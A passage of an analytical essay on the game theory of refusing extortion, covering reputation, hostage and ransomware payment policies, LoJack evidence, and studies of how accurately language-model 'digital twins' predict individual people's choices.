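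Better prediction can weaken a reputation built by imitation. Suppose that at every opportunity the gang also gets a new reading, with accuracy q, of whether the company is committed or only acting as if it were. Mailath and Samuelson, drawing on work by Ju Hu, show that an uncommitted player's guaranteed payoff then shrinks. The gang's average error in predicting the company's conduct can stay as high as (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) indefinitely, because the readings keep providing evidence that the company is uncommitted. If the gang has a perfect record of past conduct, each threat accounts for at least 0.182 of that error.

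Refusing costs three times as much as paying, so the guarantee is better than paying every time only if gangs make threats at fewer than a third of their opportunities. This requires the readings to be less than about 59% accurate. If they are more accurate, an imitator might still do well, but the theory no longer guarantees it. If a company really is committed, the same readings deter gangs sooner.

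### Refusing only some of the time

The gang holds back once the chance of refusal reaches 5/6, so the company might consider committing to refuse five threats in six and pay the sixth. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study what happens when the other side can learn about a commitment only from a limited number of past actions. They assume that the other side believes the player is committed to some fixed mixture of actions and estimates that mixture from the actions it has seen.

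The ideal mixture usually lies exactly where the other side is indifferent between two responses, so a small error in the other side's estimate of the mixture can produce the wrong response. In one example, a player would earn 1/2 if the other side knew the player's mixture exactly. With any finite number of observations, however large, the player earns about 0 on average, because the estimate falls on the wrong side of the indifference point about half the time. The player can fix this by committing to a mixture slightly inside the region where the other side prefers the response the player wants. The shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

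Suppose a gang has seen 12 of the company's responses and holds back if at least 10 were refusals. A company that refuses exactly 5/6 of the time has fewer than 10 refusals in 32% of cases and loses 8.6 on average at the next opportunity. One that refuses 95% of the time has fewer than 10 in 2% of cases and loses 0.6 on average.

A company that always refuses loses nothing if the gang has few observations, because every one shows a refusal. Muthukumar and Sahai note that the same holds for any commitment to a single action. In their model, though, the other side sees each action correctly and never doubts that the player is committed. A gang that gets unreliable reports and believes there is only a 1% chance that the company is committed would still need the longer records calculated above.

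### Threats that come only once

A company can't build a record if it will face only one threat. The gang has to decide before it sees any response, so it must rely on its initial belief and whatever reading it can take. If that initial belief is 1%, the reading must be 99.8% accurate. Once the threat arrives, refusing costs the company an extra 20 and there is no later gang to deter. A company also can't build a record if it settles in secret, or if the threatened harm would put it out of business.

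## What if the threatener sees only what kind of target it faces?

A company that has never received a threat has no record of paying or refusing, so a gang may judge it by the record of similar companies. Suppose the gang knows that a target is a private hospital and how often private hospitals have refused to pay, but can't tell which ones will refuse next. The gang is using a coarse model, which makes the same prediction for every private hospital, whatever its policy. Kidnappers who judge hostages by nationality do the same, and so would a language model that predicted how a typical hospital would respond instead of the one being threatened.

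### How many members have to refuse?

The gang's decision now depends only on the group's refuser share, ρ. With G = 10 and C = 2, the gang gains 10 − 12ρ on average from threatening a member, so threatening members is worthwhile only while ρ is below the cut-off share of five sixths. In a group of 1,000, the gang would gain 4 in total by threatening everyone if 833 members refused, and would lose 8 if 834 did.

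| Members who refuse | Gang's average gain from a threat | Refuser's loss | Yielder's loss | Group's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 30 | 10 | 12,000 |
| 500 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 833 | 0.004 | 30 | 10 | 26,660 |
| 834 | no threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A campaign that persuades half the group to refuse therefore doubles its losses and deters nobody.

One new refuser moves the share by a tenth of a percentage point. If fewer than 833 others refuse, the gang goes on threatening everyone, and the new refuser loses 30 instead of 10. If more than 833 others refuse, the gang stays away whatever this company does. Refusing helps the company only if exactly 833 others refuse, in which case it saves 10. Let t be the probability of that, and s the probability that fewer than 833 refuse. Refusing is then worthwhile if

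10t ≥ 20s,

so the company must be at least twice as likely to tip the balance as to join a group that still falls short.

Once 834 members refuse, the other 166 can free-ride on their protection. This is an equilibrium even if each commitment costs 0.3 in legal fees, because a refuser that dropped its contract would bring the threats back and lose 10. It would also expose the remaining 833 refusers to losses of 30 each.

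Refusers do better if the gang can recognise a smaller group that contains them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 companies in the industry refuse, and all of them belong to a trade association with 120 members. If the gang looks only at the industry, it finds that a tenth refuse and threatens everyone, but if it checks membership, it finds that five sixths of the association refuse and leaves the association alone. The association could also stop its other 20 members from free riding by making a penalty contract a condition of membership.

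The cut-off share assumes that the gang has time to make every profitable threat. A gang that can make only a few will choose the group where threats earn the most on average. If 40% of one group refuse and 20% of another, a threat earns an average of 5.2 against the first and 7.6 against the second, so the gang threatens only the second. The first group is safe even though its share of refusers is less than half the cut-off, but the gang makes as many threats as before.

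### Refusing to bargain for hostages

A government that refuses to pay for any of its citizens makes one decision for the whole group, which should remove the free-rider problem. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself to refusing. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage-taking is to fail. The terrorists weigh that risk against their chance of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. The government learns how much it would lose by refusing only after they have seized someone, because the loss depends on whom they hold.

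In this model, a pledge never to negotiate works under four conditions:

- the terrorists believe it
- the government has no uncertainty about what refusing will cost
- the terrorists gain only from concessions
- protection is good enough to prevent successful seizures.

Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its pledge, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. A government may learn only after making a pledge that keeping it would do more harm than conceding. With the gang's payoffs, a pledge would fail to deter if kidnappers expected the government to break it for more than one hostage in six. Sandler and Arce suggest that binding a government would take something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for giving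 in.

The third condition matters even more, because it determines whether C is positive. Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnappers 2, but the publicity is worth 3 to them even if nobody pays. C is then −1, meaning a refused demand leaves them 1 better off, so they would go on kidnapping even if every government always refused.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, thinks this kind of indifference is the main reason the American policy might not deter. Terrorists can use hostages to shield themselves from bombing, gain status over rival groups, or put pressure on some other government. Kidnappers may also not know the policy or not believe it. The policy binds only the US government, which has let families, employers and other governments make concessions. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and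 2016, 118 of them by unknown perpetrators. Jenkins believes that most of these perpetrators were criminal gangs after cash, who don't care who pays. If families usually pay, such gangs face mostly yielders when they kidnap Americans, whatever policy the US government has announced.

### Do kidnappers respond to a country's record?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that they do. Their study compares the United States and the United Kingdom with the rest of the European Union and with ten "concessionaire" countries that reportedly pay ransoms, most of which are also in the EU. The records differ less than the countries' stated policies do. Jenkins gives the share of cases that ended in concessions:

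| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten concessionaire countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Some of the American concessions in the earlier period may have come from other governments, and some from secret American deals over hostages in Lebanon.

Brandt and colleagues estimated how the rate of kidnappings responded to kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiation, using a statistical model that allows the rate to shift at certain dates. They found that those successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. They conclude that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided such an increase by holding to their policy, although terrorists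 would still seize their citizens for other reasons.

After 2001, kidnappers failed to win concessions in about 89% of American cases and 76% of cases from the ten concessionaire countries. The gang's cut-off share of 83.3% happens to lie between those figures. Nobody knows kidnappers' real payoffs, but a fairly small difference between two groups' records could make one group worth targeting and the other not.

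Other studies found no sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins reviews, concluded that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever happened to be within reach. It found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, even though France had a reputation for paying. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* covers 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

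Jenkins's own review of the database also shows no clear effect of the American policy, which dates from 1973. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year of data missing) and 48 in the 2000s. With about eight cases a year, even a substantial effect would be hard to detect.

Raw counts of kidnappings are weak evidence against deterrence because they don't adjust for how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach. If a region had four times as many Americans as French and kidnappers took 100 of each, an American would have faced a quarter of the risk a French person did. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following each group over time, but Jenkins points out that a number of kidnappings after 2001 were in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

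Paying could also increase kidnappings even if kidnappers ignored nationality, because ransoms buy weapons, and a group with more weapons can seize more people of every nationality. The rise that Brandt and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself establish that kidnappers track which governments pay. If financing were the main cause, French ransoms would endanger Americans too, and American refusals would also protect the French.

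Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it. Brazil's government freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the kidnapped US ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the following June and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, which may have protected its officials but led guerrillas to kidnap company executives instead. The executives' employers paid, and the guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

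Refusing also seriously harmed the people kidnappers did take. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. New America found that these groups freed about eight in ten hostages from EU countries, one in three from the United Kingdom and one in four from the United States. Jenkins cautions that the groups' hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the individual hostage suffers most of the harm from refusal, while any deterrence benefits all of the hostage's compatriots.

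According to Jenkins, kidnappings fell most reliably when the authorities caught the kidnappers and broke up their groups. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the kidnappers are likely to go to prison. The threat game can include this by adding an expected punishment K that the gang faces for every threat, whether or not the target pays. The gang then stops when

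ρ ≥ (G − K)/(G + C).

If K is 4, half the group must refuse instead of five sixths. If K is 8, one sixth is enough, and at 10 or above the gang makes no threats even if everyone would pay. Good policing can therefore make up for a low share of refusers.

### Trackers that thieves cannot see

Car theft gives clearer evidence of how criminals respond when they know a group's record but not which members are protected. LoJack is a radio transmitter that an owner can have hidden in a car. It transmits only after the owner reports a theft, and police can then follow its signal. The car has no sticker, so a thief can't tell whether it has LoJack.

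Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed as LoJack spread through American cities. Visible precautions such as deadbolts may send criminals to unprotected neighbours, but a hidden one such as LoJack can protect the neighbours too. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived, even though only about 1.5% to 2% of cars had it.

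In Mexico, thieves knew much more, because Ford installed LoJack in new cars of certain models sold in certain states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) used LoJack's gradual introduction across models and states to separate its effect from other changes in car theft. Thefts of the protected models fell by about 55%, but most of the prevented thefts shifted to neighbouring states, especially to the same models without LoJack. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states, or among other cars in the states that had LoJack.

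Thieves could tell whether a car was a protected model, but not whether that particular car still had the service. Ford paid for the first year, after which owners could renew for about $100 a year. Coverage fell from 100% of new cars to 40% of three-year-old ones, but the reduction in thefts stayed about the same. Owners who let the service lapse still benefited from other owners' renewals, just as the 166 yielders benefit from the 834 refusers.

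Trackers in 2% of cars can deter thieves, while a gang ignores a group in which 80% refuse, because a tracker can do a criminal far more harm than a refusal. The gang loses 2 when a target refuses, a fifth of what it gains from a payment. For a 2% share to reach the cut-off, the criminal would have to lose 49 times as much in each such encounter as a success earns, or 490 with G at 10. A tracker can come close to causing that loss because it may lead police to a "chop shop", where thieves take cars for resale or dismantling. If 2% of stolen cars carry a tracker, a shop that handles 50 a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one in that time.

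A car owner with LoJack is also better off than a hospital that commits to refuse, because the owner will probably get a stolen car back even if the tracker deters nobody. A commitment that deters nobody only adds to the hospital's losses. Even so, too few people buy LoJack, because most of the benefit goes to others. Gonzalez-Navarro reports an estimate that the benefit to other car owners was about ten times the benefit to the buyer. A hospital deciding alone whether to refuse has even less incentive.

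### Banning ransomware payments

A law can bind every member of a group at once, so nobody has to go first or can free-ride. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for it.

The British government announced a broader ban on 3 December 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), it will cover the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, as well as operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The government wants to make these organisations unattractive to criminals by removing the reward. The ban is not yet law, and the government plans to include it in its National Security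 Bill.

Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that medium and large organisations outside the ban will still be able to pay. They will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but will disclose any payment only after making it. An earlier proposal would have required them to notify officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions law. The December announcement didn't mention this requirement. Gangs could therefore switch from targeting councils to targeting private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas switched from officials to executives.

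A ban also has to change what victims do. An organisation will still pay unless the expected penalty exceeds the 20 it saves by paying. If the authorities discovered one illegal payment in four, the penalty would have to exceed 80. A ban that raised the refuser share from 20% to 70% would leave the gang's threats profitable and raise the group's average loss from 14 to 24. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia for a time outlawed kidnap ransoms with little apparent effect, and that such laws may lead people to negotiate in secret. If an attack stopped a hospital from treating patients, the government could also come under pressure to make an exception, which is the problem Lapan and Sandler described.

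Critics of the British plan object that attackers may not know which victims the ban covers. The government will tell infrastructure operators if they are on its list but, citing security, won't publish it. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. Experts had already questioned whether a targeted ban would affect which victims ransomware gangs choose, since the gangs mostly attack whoever they can break into. Gangs also do part of the damage before they demand payment, so the ban has to influence them before they attack.

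The objection is weaker for hospitals, schools and councils, which a gang can usually recognise once it is inside their network, than for a transport company that may or may not be on the list. Suppose a fifth of such companies would refuse without a ban, and every company on the list obeys it. The list would have to include 79% of them for five sixths to refuse. If it included fewer, the gang would threaten them all, and the companies on the list would suffer the consequences of refusing without being any safer than the rest.

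Supporters could reply that gangs don't need to know who is on the list, as long as they notice that British victims pay less often. If the ban covered 30% of the British organisations that gangs attack, and a fifth of the rest refused anyway, 44% of British targets would refuse. An attack there would earn 4.7 on average, compared with 7.6 in a country where only a fifth refused. A gang that had to choose between the two countries would avoid Britain. But a gang that could attack in both would do so, because both are profitable, and so would a gang that attacked whichever network it could get into.

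## How well do language models predict what a particular person will choose?

A gang that wants to base its prediction on more than a target's industry or nationality can use a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible answers to questions. Suppose the owner of a family firm would decide alone whether to pay. The gang could give the model whatever it can find about the owner and ask how the owner would respond to a demand. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin.

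In the running example, the twin has to be right 75% of the time before refusing costs the owner less than paying. If half of the targets refuse, the twin has to be right 83.3% of the time before the gang will spare anyone because of its prediction. Researchers have mostly tested twins on surveys, shopping choices and laboratory games, and most results fall short of both figures.

### How researchers score a digital twin

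To build a twin, researchers collect information about a volunteer, such as questionnaire answers or an interview transcript. They give it to the model, tell the model to answer as that person would, and then ask it questions whose real answers they have withheld. They use four main measures of accuracy, and a twin can do well on some and badly on others.

Raw accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's. Some studies also give partial credit for close answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), for example, gives a twin 0.833 of a point for answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even random answers earn substantial credit under this method, so the score is not the chance that the twin's answer is right.

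Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later, and a twin matches 72% of the original ones, its relative accuracy is 90%. This is a fair way to judge the model, since nobody can predict answers that people give almost at random. But the gang loses money on a wrong prediction whatever the reason, so the gang's threshold applies to raw accuracy (72% here).

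Correlation across individuals measures whether people predicted to give higher answers to a question did so. It is 1 if predictions and answers rise exactly in step, and 0 if the predictions carry no information about who answered what. This measure comes closest to what the gang needs, which is to tell refusers from yielders.

The gain over a demographic baseline is how much better the model predicts a person's choices when it gets the whole file on them instead of a few facts such as age, sex and political party. If there is no gain, the gang may as well use a coarse model.

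If most owners would pay, a twin that predicts payment for all of them has high raw accuracy, but its correlation counts as zero and the file has not improved the prediction.

### What a two-hour interview adds

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants and scores it on 150 of the General Social Survey's questions.

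| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

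Predicting from demographics was only about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while using the full file added another 12.4 points. With the full file, the twin's relative accuracy was 92%. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, did almost as well, with an accuracy of 72.6%, but only after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

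Part of the gain came from answers that the interview stated or made easy to infer. By the study's estimate, the interview states the answer to about 10% of the questions and gives some basis for inferring the answer to another 40%. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twin also needed much less than two hours of material. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

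The results were very different in the games, where participants chose how much money to give away, send to a partner, return to a partner or put into a common pot, and whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Within each game, predicted and actual choices had an average correlation of 0.11 when the twin had the interview and survey answers, and 0.04 when it had only demographics. The participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twin's average error with the interview and survey answers was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the sample average for everyone.

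An earlier analysis used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised the survey accuracy of interview-based twins from 65.6% to 69.4%, but left their average error in the games at about 0.28.

The study also reports higher correlations, between 0.45 and 0.57, for the games. These compare a single person's five choices with one another, so a twin scores well if it captures that people generally part with more money in some games than in others, which doesn't help a gang choose between targets.

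A decision about paying a gang resembles the games more than the survey, because money depends on it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values without showing how they act under material incentives. Their twins also favoured the highest-earning choice more than the participants did. Once a threat has arrived, paying costs the owner less than refusing, so a twin with the same bias would too often predict that an owner who would refuse will pay. The bias may depend on the training, however, since the smaller model, trained on other participants' choices, erred towards generosity instead.

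The ultimatum game would be a closer test than any of the five games. In it, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so that player takes a loss to deny the first a gain, much as a refuser does.

### Does a longer file help?

The Twin-2K-500 dataset holds more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that its original twins reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Tianyi Peng and colleagues then used the same people in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise the results, which use a score that rewards near misses:

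| What the twin received | Score |
|---|---|
| Full file | 74.8% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% |
| (Random answers) | 62.9% |

The score for the full file is misleadingly close to the owner's 75% threshold. Everything in the file added 1.4 points, and the difference between the full file and the demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The average correlation across individuals was 0.197.

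Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from the same dataset and found that twins could still reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave every average unchanged, even though no twin would match its person. A gang could use such twins to estimate what share of owners pay, but not to identify which owners to avoid.

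Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much better results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They used 500 participants and 183 questions to test three models that run on a single graphics processor. The best correlation was 0.590, and the best score, again with credit for near misses, was 78.8%. In one setup, the score was about 65% when the model had no information about the person, 70.6% when it had demographics and 76.2% when it had the full file.

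Most of those questions concern facts about people's lives, such as their work, income, housing, family and migration history. Fewer than 4% concern attitudes, values or personality. A model can often work out one fact about a household from several others, but an owner's response to extortion may not follow from anything in the file.

Predicting shopping choices is closer to the gang's problem, because the answer is yes or no. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) asked digital twins whether people in Twin-2K-500 would buy particular products at particular prices. The people themselves had answered twice, and gave the same answer 85% of the time. A small OpenAI model that read the full survey transcript matched their first answers 57.3% of the time and their second answers 55.8% of the time.

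The researchers then replaced the transcript with a short description based on seven survey questions about restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6%. Larger models that read the whole transcript were not detectably more accurate. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, but it suggests that choosing relevant evidence matters more than having a lot of it. The researchers identified the relevant evidence by checking predictions against the known choices of 20 other people. A gang with records of how earlier victims responded could do something similar.

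A threatener would rarely have interviews or 500 survey answers from its target. Public posts are a more realistic source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire on their behalf. The resulting answers were not consistently more accurate than those the models gave without any posts, or than values drawn from the general population. The models did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak, often placing them near the middle. If refusing to pay is rare and goes with an unusual temperament, refusers may be among the people whose personalities models infer least accurately from posts.

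Training a model on behaviour could work better than giving it a description of the person. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and it became better at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, later work by the same group found that telling an ordinary chat model to adopt someone's persona did not improve its predictions of individuals' choices in a similar collection of experiments.

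Models seem to predict better when the file bears more directly on the question. Interviews help predict opinions that people have more or less stated already, and household records help predict other household facts. The same amount of material adds little to predictions of how someone will act in a new situation. A gang would therefore probably learn more from one record of the owner refusing an earlier demand than from hours of conversation about other things.

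### Predicting the profile instead of the person

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined what a twin's answers consist of when the file on the person is short. They built 14,000 twins, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Every prompt listed 31 attributes of the respondent: their country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and how strongly they identified with 21 values, such as caring for nature or following rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each answered 15 questions for every twin, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The questions were asked one at a time, and each model gave 210,000 answers.

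The real respondents had answered the same questions, so each twin could be compared with one person. Suchecki and Florès also estimated the typical answer for each profile using a regression, a statistical formula that predicts answers from the 31 attributes. They applied it only to people whose answers they had not used to fit it.

| Source of the answer | Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | Correlation with the person's own answer |
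|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.586 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.549 | 0.259 |
| The regression | – | 0.436 |
| The real person | 0.436 | – |

Both models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's were, but the regression predicted individuals better than either model did. The profile accounts for 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models seldom gave different answers for two people with the same profile, even though such people often disagree.

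If a twin predicted a person's answer only by predicting the typical answer for that person's profile, its correlation with the person would be roughly the product of two figures in the table. That product is 0.586 × 0.436 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The measured correlations are only 0.02 higher, so nearly all of the twins' success with individuals came from predicting the typical answer for their profile. A stronger model might do as well as the regression, but the profile limits how much better it could do.

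Running the model again doesn't recover the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for 1,000 of the profiles, and two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. The differences between runs were random and amounted to only 12% of that unexplained variation, so averaging many runs would give a steadier version of the same answer. The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys were more consistent, repeating 95% of their survey answers.

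The models also gave some answers far too often. In the survey, 55.1% of people said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, but GPT-5-mini predicted this for only 7.6%, so it must have been wrong about at least 86% of the uninterested people. A twin with a similar lean towards "will yield" would miss most refusers. A gang that knew how earlier targets had responded could correct for this by treating a slightly higher predicted chance of refusal as a warning.

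On some questions, giving a model more information about a person brings its predictions closer to that person's answers. Park and colleagues compared their twins with a generic simulation, in which a model answered with no information about anyone. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the people they simulated 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the people they simulated 73% of the time.

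If a gang builds a twin of an owner from a short profile, the twin is a coarse model whose predictions barely change when the owner commits to refuse, because that commitment does not change the owner's age, country or general values.

### From correlation to accuracy

The thresholds apply to readings of "will refuse" or "will yield", but most of these results are correlations. To convert them, suppose that each owner has a tendency to refuse and that the twin gives each owner a score. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is r. The half of owners with the stronger tendency refuse, and the gang reads the half with the higher scores as refusers.

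We can draw the tendency and the score as distances along two arrows from the centre of a page. If the angle between the arrows is θ, a point scattered at random around the centre gives two distances whose correlation is cos θ. One distance is positive and the other negative only when the point falls in one of two wedges, each with angle θ. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full turn of 2π, so the reading is wrong with probability θ/π. Since θ = arccos(r), the accuracy is

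q = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Prediction | Correlation | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games, Park and colleagues | 0.11 | 53.5% | 1.2 |
| The 19 preregistered studies | 0.197 | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Suchecki and Florès | 0.259 | 58.3% | 1.4 |
| Gemini, Suchecki and Florès | 0.279 | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Regression, Suchecki and Florès | 0.436 | 64.4% | 1.8 |
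| Best result, Kinzinger and Hartmann | 0.590 | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| *Needed by the owner* | 0.707 | 75% | 3 |
| Yes/no survey questions, Park and colleagues | 0.76 | 77.5% | 3.4 |
| *Needed by the gang if half refuse* | 0.866 | 83.3% | 5 |

A gang whose readings had Gemini's correlation would ignore them and threaten everyone, and each refuser would lose 30. Even if the gang did act on its readings, a refuser would lose 12.3 on average, compared with 5.9 for a yielder.

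Only the result for yes/no survey questions is above the owner's threshold. Its correlation measure assumes a normally distributed tendency behind each yes or no, so it suits the conversion well. But even with a two-hour interview and the person's answers to related questions, the twin's accuracy would be too low for the gang. On these questions, participants' own answers from two weeks earlier had a correlation of 0.88 with their later ones, which converts to 84.2% accuracy and would be barely enough for the gang.

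The conversion assumes a bell curve, but some correlations are between two sets of yes/no answers with no bell curve behind them. If each set is evenly split, accuracy is (1 + r)/2, so a correlation of 0.2 gives 60% and one of 0.28 gives 64%. Both are slightly higher than the conversion gives, but still well below 75%.

Uneven groups make more difference. Suppose one owner in five refuses, r is 0.28, and the gang predicts that the fifth of owners with the highest scores will refuse. Of 100 owners, it predicts that 20 will refuse, and about 6 of those do. Its predictions are right 73% of the time, compared with 59% before, but it would be right 80% of the time if it assumed everyone would pay. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, and it needs to be 20.

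The Prisoner's Dilemma in the interview study shows the same effect in real data. Interview-based twins predicted about 60% of the choices correctly, but the correlation between predictions and choices was only 0.08. With a correlation that low, the twins could only have reached 60% because one choice was more common.

A gang could also use the twin to estimate each owner's probability of refusing, and spare only owners for whom it is at least five sixths. If half of owners refuse, the gang would spare about one owner in 2,200 when r is 0.28 and about a fifth of owners when r is 0.76. At the higher r, some refusers would escape even though the twin's overall accuracy is below the gang's threshold. But the gang would still threaten 62% of refusers. Refusers would lose 18.7 on average, compared with 9.7 for yielders, so an owner would be better off paying.

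### Reading a commitment instead of a personality

These studies measure how well a model predicts people who have made no commitment. Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, and an owner who tells an interviewer that criminals should never be paid may pay once the firm has been offline for a day. Fear, anger or pressure from employees could change the decision in either direction.

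People's inconsistency also limits how well their choices can be predicted. In the games, choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44. If the inconsistency is random, even someone who knew each person's lasting tendency exactly would predict a single choice with a correlation of about √0.44 = 0.66. That converts to 73% accuracy, which is below the owner's threshold.

A binding contract removes this limit, because the owner will refuse regardless of their mood when the demand arrives. The gang then needs to know about the contract and can ignore the owner's temperament. Some evidence suggests that language models handle such direct information better than scattered clues. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave models a person's actual personality scores instead of that person's posts, GPT-4 turned the scores into consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism.

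Suchecki and Florès also found that both models relied heavily on any attribute close in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the profile could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25% of what it could predict about people's. A published policy of never paying ransom is about as close to the gang's question as a fact can be, so a twin whose file included it would probably predict refusal.

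The prediction might then be too sensitive to the announcement, because a model that gives it as much weight as GPT-5-mini gave to caring for nature may not distinguish owners who mean it from owners who don't. Suppose every refuser publishes a policy of refusing, a tenth of yielders do too, and the twin classifies everyone with a policy as a refuser. It then classifies every refuser correctly, and its likelihood ratio is 10. If half of owners refuse, the gang doesn't threaten those with a policy, and refusers lose nothing. If only a fifth refuse, the gang would need a ratio of 20 to spare owners with a policy, so it threatens them too and each refuser loses 30.

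A twin can also predict wrongly because the contract is missing from its file. Suchecki and Florès tested how GPT-5-mini answers without important facts by withholding, for each question, the three attributes that had influenced its answers most. The profile's influence fell by about half, and the model based its answers on the remaining attributes. Nothing in those answers indicated that anything was missing. A twin that lacked the owner's contract would similarly answer from age, education and general values, and the gang would have no warning that its prediction was for an owner who was still free to pay.

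## What changes if the target is a program that can be read, run or questioned?

A twin can miss an owner's contract because it works from a file about the owner. If the company hands the decision to software, a gang that obtains the software can examine its policy directly. Game theorists study this situation with program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by submitting a different program.

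### Programs that read each other

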